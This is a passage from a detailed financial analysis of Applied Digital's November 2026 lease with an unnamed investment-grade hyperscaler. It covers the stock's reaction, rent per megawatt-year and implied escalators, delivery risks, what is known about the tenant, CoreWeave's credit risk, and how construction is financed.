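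The lease does not explain the full 15%, though. If Nvidia's news had then lifted Applied Digital by 23%, as it apparently lifted IREN and CoreWeave, the shares would have finished about 41% higher (1.15 × 1.23 = 1.41). They finished 20.3% higher, less than 5% above the level in the bulletin.

Perhaps Applied Digital responded much less to Nvidia than the others did, or the early enthusiasm for the lease faded. Or part of the 15% may already have reflected hopes for Huang's return, which Trump had called for on Sunday. Few shares trade before the market opens, so a few buyers can raise the price a lot.

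The prices of IREN and CoreWeave at 8:08 would help choose between these explanations. If both were flat, most of Applied Digital's early gain probably came from the lease, but if both were already up 12%, very little of it did. Minute-by-minute prices for all the companies would be better, although MacKinlay cautions that windows shorter than a day introduce complications.

Closing prices alone are not enough to determine how much of Applied Digital's gain came from the lease, because the gain also includes the stock's response to Nvidia and ordinary noise. The response to Nvidia can be estimated from the comparison companies only if Applied Digital would have reacted in the same way, and that assumption can't be tested with closing prices. *Event Studies*, a textbook chapter, explains that an abnormal return describes a price move and does not by itself establish its cause.

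### How the shares reacted to earlier leases

Earlier leases didn't coincide with news as big as the Nvidia news, so they give a better idea of how much a lease can move the share price. The first CoreWeave leases had the largest effect, with the shares rising by nearly half in one day in June 2025. But those leases marked a one-time change, from a small company that hosted cryptocurrency miners to one that leased data centers for AI, so the later hyperscaler leases are more comparable with November's.

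| Lease | Contracted revenue | Share price reaction | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, 200 MW | $5.0 billion | Nearly +7% | Before the market opened |
| April 2026, 300 MW | $7.5 billion | +12.1% | At the close |
| June 2026, 210 MW | $5.2 billion | +7.8% to nearly +9% | After hours for the higher figure |
| November 2026, 150 MW | $5.4 billion | +20.3%, or about −3 points relative to IREN and CoreWeave | At the close |

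The October figure comes from Asianet Newsable. It also reported the June rise of nearly 9% in after-hours trading, though Prior put the gain at 7.8%. The shares had already risen 3.3% in the regular session before the June announcement, so adding the two moves would overstate the reaction to it.

The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Stock Jumps 10% on $7.5B AI Hyperscaler Lease* put the April reaction at 10%. The 12.1% figure comes from Fusion Media's price history and is the closing gain on April 23, apparently the day of the announcement. Trading that day was the heaviest of the month. The shares fell 3.8% the next day, leaving a two-day gain of 7.9%.

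The share price reactions are roughly proportional to the size of the leases, with a rise of about 1.4% to 1.7% for each $1 billion of contracted revenue. That ratio would suggest a rise of about 8% for the November lease. This is above the range of −10 to +5 points from the comparison with IREN and CoreWeave, but compatible with the comparison with Cipher.

The regularity may be a coincidence, however. Between March 25 and April 24, the shares moved more than 10% on four days besides April 23, including gains of 14.0% and 15.6%, both larger than the lease-day gain. The earlier figures also include market movements. Because the shares have a beta of 3.25, a 1% rise in the S&P 500 would account for more than 3 percentage points of any reaction. Financial news sites are also more likely to write about a lease when the shares jump, so published figures probably overstate the typical effect.

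Judging by the dollar gains, investors seem to have been less impressed in November than in April. With roughly 280 million shares outstanding, the April gain of $3.92 a share added about $1.1 billion to the company's market value, while the November gain of $2.33 added about $700 million, including the effect of the rally. The April lease was only about 40% larger in contracted revenue. This is consistent with Daniel Roberts's remark that investors had become more selective.

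Investors may also have expected the November lease. On the October earnings call, Applied Digital said it was aiming for 250 MW of expansion leases by the end of 2026, according to Equibles. An announcement moves the price only to the extent that it surprises investors. If a lease was worth 10% of the share price and investors had thought it 60% likely, the price already included 6 points, and the signing would add only the other 4. MacKinlay notes that event studies have been less useful for partly expected events, because the price reflects some of the effect before the measurement starts.

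## The terms of the 150 MW lease

The new tenant has leased 150 MW of critical IT load for 18 years at a total rent of about $5.4 billion, which is more per megawatt than any of Applied Digital's earlier tenants agreed to pay. The size of the difference depends on whether the rent rises every year or stays level, which the announced totals show only indirectly.

### What the company announced

If the tenant exercises every renewal option, the 18-year lease will run for 33 years and bring in about $12.7 billion, according to International Business Times. The 15 years of renewals match those in CoreWeave's leases. Renewal options normally favor the tenant. In 2046, when the base term should end, the tenant can renew if the contract rent is lower than what other landlords charge, and otherwise it can leave or negotiate a lower rent.

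Two of Applied Digital's other 2026 leases, at Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3, are bigger than the November lease, although Scott called it the company's biggest ever. They are worth about $7.5 billion each and cover twice as many megawatts. The November lease has the longest base term and the highest rent per megawatt.

The location is less clear. Scott places the lease at Polaris Forge 1 in Ellendale, and the same article describes the campus as 400 MW with CoreWeave as its only tenant. CoreWeave has already leased all 400 MW, so the new lease could be there only if Applied Digital adds another building. That is possible, because executives said in October that they were seeking "expansion" leases, which suggests additions to existing campuses.

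Polaris Forge 2, near Harwood, is another candidate. Its first two buildings have only about 100 MW unleased, which is too little for this lease. But its tenant has a right of first refusal on 800 MW more, according to Fierce Network, so the company had plans to expand there as well. International Business Times names no site. The site matters to investors because the power supply, the permits and much of the construction cost depend on it.

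It is also unclear whether the lease is take-or-pay. Applied Digital used that term prominently when it announced the Polaris Forge 3 lease in May, and Asianet Newsable reported that the June lease was also take-or-pay. Neither International Business Times nor Scott applies the term to the November lease, and Scott uses it only for CoreWeave's.

The new lease is probably take-or-pay. Applied Digital said the lease's pricing and terms were better than those of earlier agreements, and giving up take-or-pay would have been a large concession. The company also counts the full $5.4 billion as contracted revenue, as it did with the earlier leases. Take-or-pay is still an inference, because a lease can be better overall but weaker on one point.

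### Rent per megawatt-year

Applied Digital's claim of better pricing is easier to check. Dividing the contracted revenue by the megawatts and the years puts leases of different sizes and lengths on the same scale:

$$\frac{\$5.4\ \text{billion}}{150\ \text{MW} \times 18\ \text{years}} = \$2.0\ \text{million per MW-year}$$

The same calculation for the earlier leases gives lower figures. For CoreWeave it uses the terms reported by MarketBeat (2026).

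| Lease | Critical IT load | Base term | Contracted revenue | Average rent per MW-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, 2025 | 400 MW | 15 years | $11.0 billion | $1.83 million |
| Polaris Forge 2, October 2025 | 200 MW | 15 years | $5.0 billion | $1.67 million |
| Delta Forge 1, April 2026 | 300 MW | 15 years | $7.5 billion | $1.67 million |
| Polaris Forge 3, May 2026 | 300 MW | 15 years | $7.5 billion | $1.67 million |
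| Delta Forge 2, June 2026 | 210 MW | 15 years | $5.2 billion | $1.65 million |
| November 2026 | 150 MW | 18 years | $5.4 billion | $2.00 million |

The rent in the November lease is about 20% above what the other hyperscalers pay, which matches Scott's figure, but only 9% above what CoreWeave pays. CoreWeave may pay extra because its credit is weak. The new tenant is investment grade, so weak credit can't explain its higher rent.

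According to Scott, the investment bank Roth Capital saw the pricing as support for its long-held view of where Applied Digital's rents were heading. But one lease is weak evidence of a trend. The hyperscaler rents barely changed between October 2025 and June 2026, and the whole increase came with the latest lease.

A higher rent does not necessarily mean a higher profit. Applied Digital may have agreed to supply more equipment, or the site may be more expensive to build on. The delivery date probably doesn't explain the higher rent, at least compared with the June lease, because Applied Digital expects to deliver the capacity for both leases in the first half of 2028.

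### Deriving the annual increase

Comparing average rents can be misleading when leases have different lengths. Many long leases contain an escalator, a clause that raises the rent by a fixed percentage each year. Because the rent is highest in the final years, a longer lease has a higher average rent than a shorter one that starts at the same level.

The company's two totals make it possible to estimate the escalator. Suppose the rent starts at F and grows at a single rate g throughout the base term and the renewals. The total over n years is then:

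$$\text{total} = F \times \frac{(1+g)^n - 1}{g}$$

Dividing the 33-year total by the 18-year total removes F and leaves only the growth rate:

$$\frac{(1+g)^{33} - 1}{(1+g)^{18} - 1} = \frac{12.7}{5.4} = 2.35$$

The left side is 2.25 at a growth rate of 2.5% and 2.46 at 3.5%. At 3% it is 2.35, so the implied escalator is 3% a year. At that rate, 18 years of rent add up to 23.4 times the first year's rent. The first year's rent is therefore $5.4 billion divided by 23.4, or about $231 million, which is $1.54 million per megawatt.

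For comparison, the June lease for Delta Forge 2 would also bring in about $12.7 billion if every renewal option were exercised, but for 210 MW over 30 years. Its 15-year base term is half of the full term, so the equation simplifies to (1 + g)¹⁵ = 1.44, which gives an annual growth rate of about 2.5%.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base-term revenue | $5.2 billion over 15 years | $5.4 billion over 18 years |
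| Revenue with all renewals | $12.7 billion over 30 years | $12.7 billion over 33 years |
| Implied escalator | About 2.5% | About 3% |
| Implied first-year rent | $291 million | $231 million |
| Implied first-year rent per MW | $1.38 million | $1.54 million |

On these figures, the starting rent rose by about 11%, which accounts for roughly half of the 21% rise in average rent. The rest comes from the longer term and the steeper escalator. Extending the June lease to 18 years would raise its average rent from $1.65 million to $1.72 million per megawatt-year, because the three added years would have the highest rents. Raising its escalator to 3% as well would bring the average to $1.80 million. The higher starting rent accounts for the remaining $0.20 million.

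The Polaris Forge 3 lease gives a similar result. Applied Digital valued it at $7.5 billion, or $18.2 billion with every renewal. If the full term is 30 years, the implied escalator is 2.4% and the first-year rent is $1.40 million per megawatt, so the November lease's starting rent per megawatt is about 9% higher.

All of these results are approximate because the company rounds its totals to the nearest $100 million. The true increase in starting rent between June and November could be anywhere from 6% to 16%. The difference between the escalators is more certain, because the ranges that rounding allows, 2.3% to 2.6% for June and about 2.85% to 3.15% for November, do not overlap.

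### Whether the rent really rises every year

The assumption of steady growth adds more uncertainty than rounding does, and the company's payment schedule gives reason to doubt it. According to Prior's account of the October quarterly report, the leases signed by then required tenants to pay $2.36 billion for the year to May 2029. Subtracting the other listed amounts from the $35.7 billion total leaves about $4.69 billion for the following two years combined, or roughly $2.35 billion a year. A 2.5% escalator would have raised the two-year figure to at least $4.9 billion.

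The payments under the older leases therefore look almost level. If they are, the large renewal totals must come from a jump in rent when the base term ends. For the June lease, the rent would average $1.65 million per megawatt-year for the first 15 years and $2.38 million for the next 15, a rise of 44%. Rent growing 2.5% a year would produce the same rise, so the totals alone are consistent with either a yearly increase or a jump at renewal.

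If the November lease is also level, the tenant will pay $300 million a year from the start instead of $231 million. November's starting rent is about 11% higher than June's if both leases have steady escalators and about 21% higher if neither does. Applied Digital's claim of better pricing holds in both cases.

Investors would care about the difference even though the 18-year total is the same. With a 3% escalator, the yearly rent would not reach $300 million until the tenth year, and about $1.1 billion of the $5.4 billion would be due in the last three years. Rent paid that late is worth less today and can't cover interest in the early years.

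Applied Digital's schedule of payments due from tenants should help show whether the rent is level or rises each year. The company signed the lease a week before its quarter ended on November 30, so its next quarterly report should include the new payments. The lease should add about $300 million to the schedule for each of the years ending in May 2030 and May 2031 if the rent is level, or about $240 million if it rises 3% a year. Revenue won't show the difference, because under US accounting rules a landlord normally spreads a rent with fixed increases evenly over the lease. Applied Digital would therefore report about $300 million a year either way.

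### What could delay or reduce the rent

Applied Digital expects to start handing over the new capacity in the first half of 2028, according to International Business Times. The date depends on development milestones, utility arrangements and regulatory approvals.

The schedule is feasible but leaves little room for a late start. Applied Digital told investors that its standard 150 MW building takes about 14 to 18 months to build and commission, according to Basis Desk's *Applied Digital Files SEC Update on 150 MW AI Factories* (2026), a summary of a presentation filed with the US securities regulator. To finish a building by the end of June 2028, the company would have to start by the end of April 2027 if the work takes 14 months, or by the end of December 2026 if it takes 18. The deadline is somewhat looser because delivery only has to begin by then, and the first halls can open before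 the last are complete.

Staged delivery also means the first calendar year will bring in less than a full year's rent. Part of CoreWeave's second building opened in 25 MW halls, and the new lease would need six halls of that size. If the first hall opened on April 1, 2028 and another followed each month, the tenant would pay about $125 million in 2028, based on a starting rent of $231 million a year. It would pay about $173 million if all six halls opened on April 1.

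Applied Digital has less control over the power supply than over any other condition. A finished hall earns no revenue until the utility can supply it, and the utility may first have to build a substation or strengthen its lines. In May, the company said Polaris Forge 3 would use grid power and expected initial operations there in August 2027. The November announcement is more tentative and includes a six-month window and a warning about utility arrangements. The new site's power may therefore be less certain, although companies often include such warnings as a precaution.

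Permits could cause a similar delay. A local authority or environmental regulator can hold up a project before construction starts, when the builder can do little to make up the time. The risk depends on the location. An extra building on a campus that already has power and roads would probably need fewer approvals than a new campus.

Applied Digital will be building other projects at the same time. After signing the lease, it had 1,310 MW of leased capacity still to deliver. It expects to deliver the 210 MW at Delta Forge 2 in the same half-year that the new lease starts, and parts of Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 may also open in 2028. If these projects share contractors, electrical equipment or managers, a problem at one could delay the others. But a company that repeats a standard design should make fewer mistakes with each building.

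A short delay would postpone the rent without necessarily reducing it. If Applied Digital delivered the whole 150 MW six months late, it would wait six months longer for its first $115 million to $150 million of rent, depending on whether the rent escalates. Data center leases usually start the base term when the space is ready. If this one does, the tenant would still owe rent for the full 18 years. Applied Digital would have to pay interest on its construction debt during the delay.

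**Late-delivery penalties** would make a delay more expensive. Data center landlords often agree to give tenants free rent if the space is late. No such penalty appears in the reported terms of the November lease or in the list of risks in the company's May release, so any estimate of its size is only an illustration. If the tenant received one day of free rent for each day of delay, a 90-day delay would cost Applied Digital $57 million to $74 million, in addition to postponing the first payment.

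Applied Digital could lose the lease after a long delay, if the new tenant has the kind of termination right that the annual report lists as a risk. The number of months of delay that would trigger such a right isn't public. Take-or-pay wouldn't protect Applied Digital, because it obliges the tenant to pay only for capacity that the landlord has delivered. If the tenant left, Applied Digital could look for another, and in a strong market it might get a higher rent. But a tenant has the most reason to terminate when rents have fallen and it can find cheaper space elsewhere, and a replacement would then pay Applied Digital less too.

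Construction overruns normally leave the rent unchanged and reduce the landlord's return on the building. Investors measure that return by yield on cost, the building's annual operating income divided by what it cost to build. If a building expected to yield 11% costs 10% more than planned, its yield falls to 10%. That one-point loss matters a great deal to a company that borrows much of the money, because its interest payments don't fall with the yield. A lease can pass some extra costs on to the tenant, especially for changes the tenant requests, but the announced terms don't show how this lease divides them.

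Some risks remain after the building opens. In May, Applied Digital listed power disruptions and equipment failures among the risks to its results. Data center tenants commonly receive rent credits when power or cooling fails, and repeated failures can give them a right to leave. The tenant's promise to pay for unused capacity therefore protects Applied Digital if the tenant doesn't need the space, but Applied Digital still has to keep the capacity available for 18 years.

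## What is known about the unnamed tenant and why its identity matters

Faisal reported that Applied Digital described the tenant only as a "tier-one", investment-grade hyperscaler. Press accounts of the announcement don't indicate whether the tenant is new to the company or already leases another campus. No established news outlet appears to have identified the tenant by early December 2026.

"Investment grade" is the most useful of the company's three descriptions of the tenant. The term has a fixed meaning, and a listed company would risk a fraud suit by using it falsely. "Tier-one" is a marketing term with no agreed definition. "Hyperscaler" is loose too, since Applied Digital has used it for CoreWeave.

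### Oracle, and possibly Meta

One of Applied Digital's earlier unnamed tenants is now known to be Oracle. The developer didn't name the company that leased Polaris Forge 2, near Harwood, in October 2025. By March 2026, a North Dakota Monitor story in Minot Daily News' *Data center developer invests east, looks west* (2026) listed Oracle among the developer's largest announced customers. Cass County Electric, the local cooperative, then told its members in its *May Editorial* that Oracle had signed a 15-year lease for the Harwood campus. The cooperative is a good source because it will supply the site's power and had to assess the risk of doing so.

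The hyperscaler with three leases, at Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2, is harder to identify. The best clue is a Bloomberg report of November 14. *Data centres demand power guarantees from Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) summarized it the next day. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported that Applied Digital had asked tenants, including Oracle and Meta, to provide guarantees worth billions of dollars before it signed leases with them. Neither company would comment.

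Applied Digital had only three AI tenants at the time, including CoreWeave and Oracle. If Meta was already a tenant, it must be the third, with leases worth $20.2 billion. But the guarantees were for leases not yet signed, so Meta may only have been negotiating. In that case, it could be the November tenant or have signed nothing. Identifying Meta as either the third tenant or the November tenant is speculation.

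It is also unclear whether the November tenant is new. In April, Applied Digital advertised the Delta Forge 1 tenant as new, and in May it stressed that the same tenant had returned for Polaris Forge 3. In November it did not say whether the tenant was new or returning, perhaps at the tenant's request. The company called the tenant with three leases "high investment-grade", but Faisal's account of the November lease leaves out "high". That might point to a different tenant, but one adjective in a secondhand account is very weak evidence.

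Knowing the new building's location would help identify the tenant. Oracle has a right of first refusal on another 800 MW at Harwood, so if the building is there, the tenant is either Oracle or a company that leased it after Oracle declined. If it is at Ellendale, as Scott reported, the tenant is new to that campus, because the only current tenant, CoreWeave, is not investment grade. It could still be one of the two hyperscalers that lease at other Applied Digital campuses.

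The tenant's name may come out in the local press, as Oracle's did in the Harwood case about five months after the lease announcement. A large data center needs a power contract, and often a substation and a public hearing, so many people outside the two companies learn about it.

### Why the name can stay private

The tenant is usually the one that wants secrecy. If it is named, competitors can learn where, when and how much computing capacity it is adding, and sellers of land and electrical equipment can learn that a rich buyer is in a hurry. A famous name can also attract opposition. Two North Dakota counties passed moratoriums on data centers in early 2026, and residents had already objected to the Harwood project when Applied Digital announced it. Applied Digital has its own reason for secrecy, because the other hyperscalers might ask why this tenant is paying about 20% more per megawatt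 than they are.

US securities rules leave room for Applied Digital to withhold the tenant's name. Item 1.01 of Form 8-K requires a listed company to report a "material definitive agreement" within four business days and identify the parties, but it covers only agreements made outside the ordinary course of business. Leasing data centers is Applied Digital's ordinary business, so it can argue that a new lease doesn't qualify and announce it in a press release instead. That argument fails if the company's business depends substantially on the contract. Such dependence would be hard to show for one lease that makes up 13% of contracted revenue, but easier for a tenant that accounts for half.

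A company that depends that heavily on a contract must also file it, normally with its next periodic report. Item 601 of Regulation S-K, the rulebook for what US companies disclose, lets the company black out terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential. Since 2019 companies have not needed advance permission to do this, but the regulator's staff can ask to see the full text and challenge the redactions. It would be awkward for Applied Digital to call the tenant's name immaterial, because it promotes the tenant's credit quality in every announcement.

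US accounting standards require a company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, and how much, but they don't require the customer's name, so investors may see only "Customer A". Until 2020, Regulation S-K also required the name if losing the customer would seriously harm the company. The SEC replaced that requirement with a more general duty to describe dependence on customers.

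The 10% test also applies to revenue already earned, so the new tenant may not reach it for years. Once all 150 MW are in service, the lease should add about $300 million a year to reported revenue. The older leases require payments of about $2.36 billion in the year to May 2029, so the new tenant would provide about 11% of the combined rent. If Applied Digital had more than about $340 million of other revenue that year, the tenant's share of total revenue would fall below 10%. The tenant could reach 10% sooner if it pays for a lot of fit-out work before the building opens, or if it already leases another campus.

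### What shareholders can't check

**The exact rating** matters because investment grade covers ten steps, from AAA down to BBB-. Wisconsin, for example, requires large electricity customers rated below A- to post collateral. S&P cut Oracle's rating in July 2026, according to *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub* (Stan, 2026), and Oracle said the collateral rule could cost it more than $7 billion for one campus. A tenant rated AA would not have to post collateral under the same rule, yet Applied Digital could describe both companies as investment grade.

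Applied Digital said that about 75% of its contracted revenue comes from investment-grade tenants, according to *AI-fastighetsbolag skriver hyresavtal värt över 50 miljarder* (Stenlund, 2026). The lease book supports this, since CoreWeave's $11.0 billion is the only part that isn't investment grade, which leaves $30.6 billion of $41.6 billion, or 73.6%. The same calculation gives 64.5% for May, when the company reported about 65%, and 69.6% for June, when it reported about 70% in its Delta Forge 2 announcement (Applied Digital, 2026). The company rounded up slightly more in November than in those months.

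That share depends on tenants keeping their current credit ratings. Oracle's Harwood lease is worth $5.0 billion, so if Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, the share would fall to about 62%, or to 49% if Oracle is also the November tenant.

**Customer concentration** depends on the name too. The November lease could make Applied Digital's revenue more diverse or much less so:

| If the November tenant is | Its share of contracted revenue | Largest tenant's share |
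|---|---|---|
| A new customer | 13% | 49% |
| Oracle | 25% | 49% |
| The hyperscaler with three leases | 62% | 62% |

The hyperscaler with three leases accounted for 56% of contracted revenue before November, so in the first two cases Applied Digital now depends on it less. In the third, more than three fifths of the rent would depend on one company, which would have considerable power in later negotiations, including over renewals and late delivery. Applied Digital lists dependence on its principal customers among its risks.

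**A parent guarantee** makes a company legally responsible for its subsidiary's rent. Large companies often sign leases through subsidiaries that may own very little, and a parent with an excellent credit rating doesn't automatically owe what its subsidiary owes. At a 974 MW campus in Michigan, the tenant is Oracle America Cloud Services LLC, but Oracle Corporation guarantees the leases, according to KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency that rated the project's $14 billion of notes BBB. Investors in that project can look up both companies, but Applied Digital's shareholders don't know who signed the November lease or whether a parent guarantees it.

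The guarantees that Bloomberg described usually cover the cost of connecting a site to the grid. They protect the utility, or a developer that has promised to pay the utility, if the project collapses. For the Harwood site, Cass County Electric lists prepayment, irrevocable letters of credit and guarantees among its safeguards. Neither these safeguards nor the guarantees Bloomberg described oblige anyone to pay 18 years of rent.

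If the tenant is publicly traded, its spending plans are public, because hyperscalers tell investors each quarter how much they expect to spend on data centers. A cut would not release a solvent tenant from a take-or-pay lease, but it would make the tenant less likely to renew or expand, and more likely to use any right it has to leave if the building is late. Delivery is not due to begin until 2028, so Applied Digital's shareholders would want early warning of a cut.

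A landlord can answer some of these questions without naming the tenant. For notes backed by an 80 MW data center in Virginia, KBRA reported that it had judged the single, unnamed hyperscale tenant to be of high credit quality. Investors have no such outside assessment of the tenant in the November lease, only the landlord's description.

### How much the lenders' terms will reveal

Lenders will see more of the lease than shareholders do. US rules against selective disclosure allow a bank or bond fund to read it before lending if it agrees to keep it confidential. One argument is that shareholders could therefore judge the lease from the price of the debt, because lenders would charge more or lend less if the lease were weak.

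CoreWeave's borrowing is good evidence that lenders consider the credit of a borrower's customers as well as the borrower's own. In late November it was marketing a $4.3 billion loan tied to its contract with Meta, at 3.25 percentage points over a benchmark rate, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). Its 2031 bonds yielded close to 18% that same week. Meta's contract can't explain the whole gap, since a loan like this normally also has a claim on the chips, but lenders plainly saw the two debts as very different risks.

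The interest rates on Applied Digital's own debt are a much less clear signal. Its notes for Oracle's campus at Harwood pay 6.75%, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Lowenstein Represents Applied Digital in Pricing of $2.15 Billion*, and its June 2026 notes for a building at CoreWeave's campus pay 7%. The rates differ by only a quarter of a percentage point, although Oracle is investment grade and CoreWeave's bonds trade as distressed debt. Yet notes sold in November 2025 for the same CoreWeave campus pay 9.25%, so timing and construction progress seem to have mattered more than the tenant's name. With the June notes, Applied Digital also promised to fund the building to completion, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Seeks $1.59 Billion Debt Raise*.

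Similarly, Cipher had Amazon Web Services as a tenant in Texas, but Fitch rated the company's $1.4 billion of notes BB-, below investment grade, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining's $1.4 billion secured notes at 'BB-'* (2025). Fitch was concerned that the building might not be ready on time. A high interest rate on debt for the November lease could therefore mean a weak tenant, a tight schedule or a bad month in the bond market.

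Lenders also have a shorter horizon than shareholders. The Harwood notes fall due in 2031, about a decade before Oracle's lease ends. Noteholders care about the later rent mainly because Applied Digital will need it to refinance the notes, whereas much of the shareholders' return comes after the debt is repaid. The evidence may also be slow to arrive. According to Stenlund, Applied Digital has given dates in the first half of 2027 for completing the debt financing on three other campuses, but no date is reported for the new building.

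### CoreWeave and the limits of take-or-pay

Investors can examine CoreWeave more closely than any other tenant, and what they find is worrying. Its leases make up about a quarter of Applied Digital's contracted revenue but a much larger share of the rent due soon. At CoreWeave's average rate, the 250 MW now in service should bring in roughly $340 million between September 2026 and May 2027, nearly three quarters of the $468 million that all tenants owe for the period.

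An 18% bond yield can be turned into a rough probability of default. Suppose that a safe bond yields 4% and that bondholders would recover 40 cents on the dollar if CoreWeave failed. To break even against the safe bond, they need the extra 14 points a year to cover a 60% loss whenever a default happens:

$$\text{annual default probability} \approx \frac{18\% - 4\%}{1 - 0.40} \approx 23\%$$

The true probability is probably lower than 23%, because investors demand a higher return for holding debt this risky. The yield comes from a single report, by Scott. Even half of 23% would be alarming for a tenant with about 14 years left on its leases.

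Scott argues that Applied Digital's direct exposure is limited because the leases are take-or-pay, and that the real danger is CoreWeave's lenders withdrawing their support. The second point is right, but it undermines the first. Take-or-pay obliges a tenant to pay rent even if it has too few customers, but it doesn't ensure that the tenant has the money. If CoreWeave couldn't refinance its debts, it could fail while still owing all the rent. It expected to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter of 2026, more than nine times a quarter's rent on the 250 MW.

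US bankruptcy law would then limit what Applied Digital could claim. A bankrupt tenant can reject a lease and leave, or keep it if it makes up missed payments and shows that it can pay in future. It normally has 120 days to decide, which a court can extend by 90, and it is supposed to pay rent in the meantime. If it rejects the lease, the law caps the landlord's claim for future rent at the greater of one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, up to a maximum of three years' rent.

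Rent for the 250 MW averages about $467 million a year, so with 14 years left, CoreWeave would still owe about $6.5 billion. Fifteen percent of 14 years is 2.1 years, so Applied Digital could claim about $980 million, plus any overdue rent. That claim would normally rank with CoreWeave's other unsecured debts. If unsecured creditors recovered 40 cents on the dollar, Applied Digital would receive about $390 million, or 6% of the remaining rent. A security deposit or letter of credit might make payment faster and more certain, though courts often count it toward the 15% cap.

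A parent guarantee can be worth more to a landlord than take-or-pay wording because the bankruptcy cap limits the landlord's claim against the bankrupt tenant, while courts have generally held that a solvent guarantor still owes the full amount. If a hyperscaler's subsidiary rejected a lease in bankruptcy that its parent had guaranteed, the landlord could pursue the parent for the rest, minus any rent from a new tenant.

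Applied Digital would also still have the building. If it re-leased the 250 MW at the $1.67 million per megawatt-year that its earlier hyperscaler tenants pay, it would lose about $50 million a year compared with CoreWeave's rent. A year of vacancy would cost more than nine times as much, and interest on the construction debt would continue meanwhile. A replacement tenant paying the November lease's rate of $2.0 million per megawatt-year would pay more than CoreWeave does. But CoreWeave is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when a replacement would be hardest to find.

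The lenders with claims on CoreWeave's chips might prevent a vacancy. The chips generate no revenue without power and cooling, and moving thousands of liquid-cooled servers takes time, so the lenders might prefer to pay the rent themselves or find another operator to take over the lease. They would probably ask for a lower rent first.

Applied Digital has already capped its leasing to junk-rated neoclouds like CoreWeave, partly to avoid the extra security that utilities demand for them, Bloomberg reported. Chief executive Wes Cummins told Bloomberg that the company prefers 70% investment-grade tenants and 30% others. If he was measuring by contracted revenue, Applied Digital could add only about $2.1 billion of leases with weaker tenants before their share reached 30%, enough for about 77 MW at CoreWeave's rates.

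## How construction is financed and what interest does to the profit

Applied Digital has to start paying for the new building long before the tenant pays any rent, and its business generates far too little cash to cover the cost. In the year to May 2026, its operations generated $89.7 million of cash, while it spent $2.87 billion on property and equipment, according to its July results (Applied Digital, 2026). Investors and lenders supply the difference, and what they charge reduces the amount of rent left for shareholders.

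### From equity to rent at one building

CoreWeave's third building at Polaris Forge 1 is an example of how construction is financed. It has a capacity of 150 MW, the same as the building for the November lease.

Construction starts with equity, which is money from the owners that has no fixed repayment date. Lenders usually want owners to put this money in first because it absorbs the first losses. The company then takes out a bridge loan, a short-term loan it expects to replace with long-term debt. In April 2026, Applied Digital announced plans for one of up to $300 million for this building, and Goldman Sachs then led the lending.

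In June, an Applied Digital subsidiary sold $1.59 billion of notes that pay 7% a year and are due in 2031. It used part of the proceeds to repay the bridge loan, and the rest will fund construction. The notes are project financing, meaning debt secured on one building and its lease and repaid from that building's rent. Once the building is fully open, CoreWeave's rent should average about $275 million a year, compared with $111 million of annual interest on the notes.

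Applied Digital plans to finance the November lease in the same order. Equity will come first, from its balance sheet and a $5 billion partnership with Macquarie Asset Management, part of the Australian bank Macquarie, followed by project financing, according to International Business Times. The company says it has put in the initial equity. It also has a revolving credit line, with $430 million committed by July, for work on its campuses before and after a tenant signs.

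### What Macquarie receives before common shareholders

Macquarie invests in the subsidiaries that own the AI data centers, so it is paid from their income before any of it reaches Applied Digital's shareholders. According to MarketBeat, Applied Digital had drawn $900 million from the partnership by January 2026, and its chief financial officer, Saidal Mohmand, later said that signing a hyperscaler lease had given the company access to the other $4.1 billion.

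The investor receives preferred units, which entitle it to a dividend before common shareholders receive anything. These come with common units, which give the investor a share of whatever profit remains.

Macquarie's stake appears to make up most or all of the "redeemable noncontrolling interest" in Applied Digital's accounts. This item was $517 million in November 2025, according to the company's quarterly report, and $923 million in February 2026, according to the filing on Equibles. By the end of May it had reached $1.96 billion.

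Preferred dividends came to $60.1 million in the quarter to August 31, according to Scott. That is about $240 million a year, which implies a dividend rate of roughly 12% on the May balance. The true rate would be lower if Macquarie invested more over the summer, but it is clearly well above the 7% that Applied Digital pays on its June notes.

Applied Digital paid the $60.1 million dividend in kind, adding it to what it owes instead of paying cash. This saves cash while the buildings are unfinished. But at 12% a year, the claim doubles in about six years, and all of it ranks ahead of the common shareholders.

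### Why interest exceeds rent

In the quarter to August 31, Applied Digital's interest expense was $113.1 million and its base rent from tenants was $65.8 million, according to Scott. Interest exceeded rent mainly because noteholders lend the full amount at the start and earn interest on it from the first day, while tenants pay rent only on finished halls.

The company's 7% notes fund CoreWeave's third building, and its $2.15 billion of 6.75% notes fund the 200 MW leased to Oracle at Harwood. Neither project earned rent that quarter, but interest on the two issues costs about $64 million in a full quarter, nearly as much as the whole company's base rent. The $2.35 billion of 9.25% notes from November 2025 cost another $54 million a quarter.

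In a later article, Scott put interest expense for the same quarter at $77.4 million. This lower figure is probably net of the interest that Applied Digital earned on unspent cash, because the company reports interest that way in its July results. The gap of about $36 million is roughly what $3.5 billion would earn in three months at 4%, and the company's cash fell from $4.2 billion to $2.9 billion over the quarter. Accounting rules also require companies to add some of the interest on unfinished buildings to the buildings' cost, which could explain part of the gap. Even the lower figure exceeds the rent, and adding the preferred dividends brings the total to 2.1 times the rent.

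Reported rent can also overstate the cash available to pay interest, because the company records rent evenly over the lease. Applied Digital reported $12 million of rent in the quarter when CoreWeave started paying, but it received only about $8 million in cash from its leases, according to MarketBeat.

The shortfall should shrink as buildings open. At full occupancy, CoreWeave's third building and Oracle's 200 MW would bring in about $608 million a year on average, compared with $256 million of interest on the notes that finance them. But Applied Digital keeps borrowing for new buildings, so its total interest could exceed its rent for some time even if each finished building is profitable.

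### The campuses that still need funding

On November 2, chief executive Wes Cummins said that roughly 800 MW still needed funding, which matches the 810 MW at Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2. According to Scott, JPMorgan's credit analysts estimated in October that three campuses, evidently these, needed about $9.7 billion, of which $7.8 billion would be debt. The November lease adds another 150 MW.

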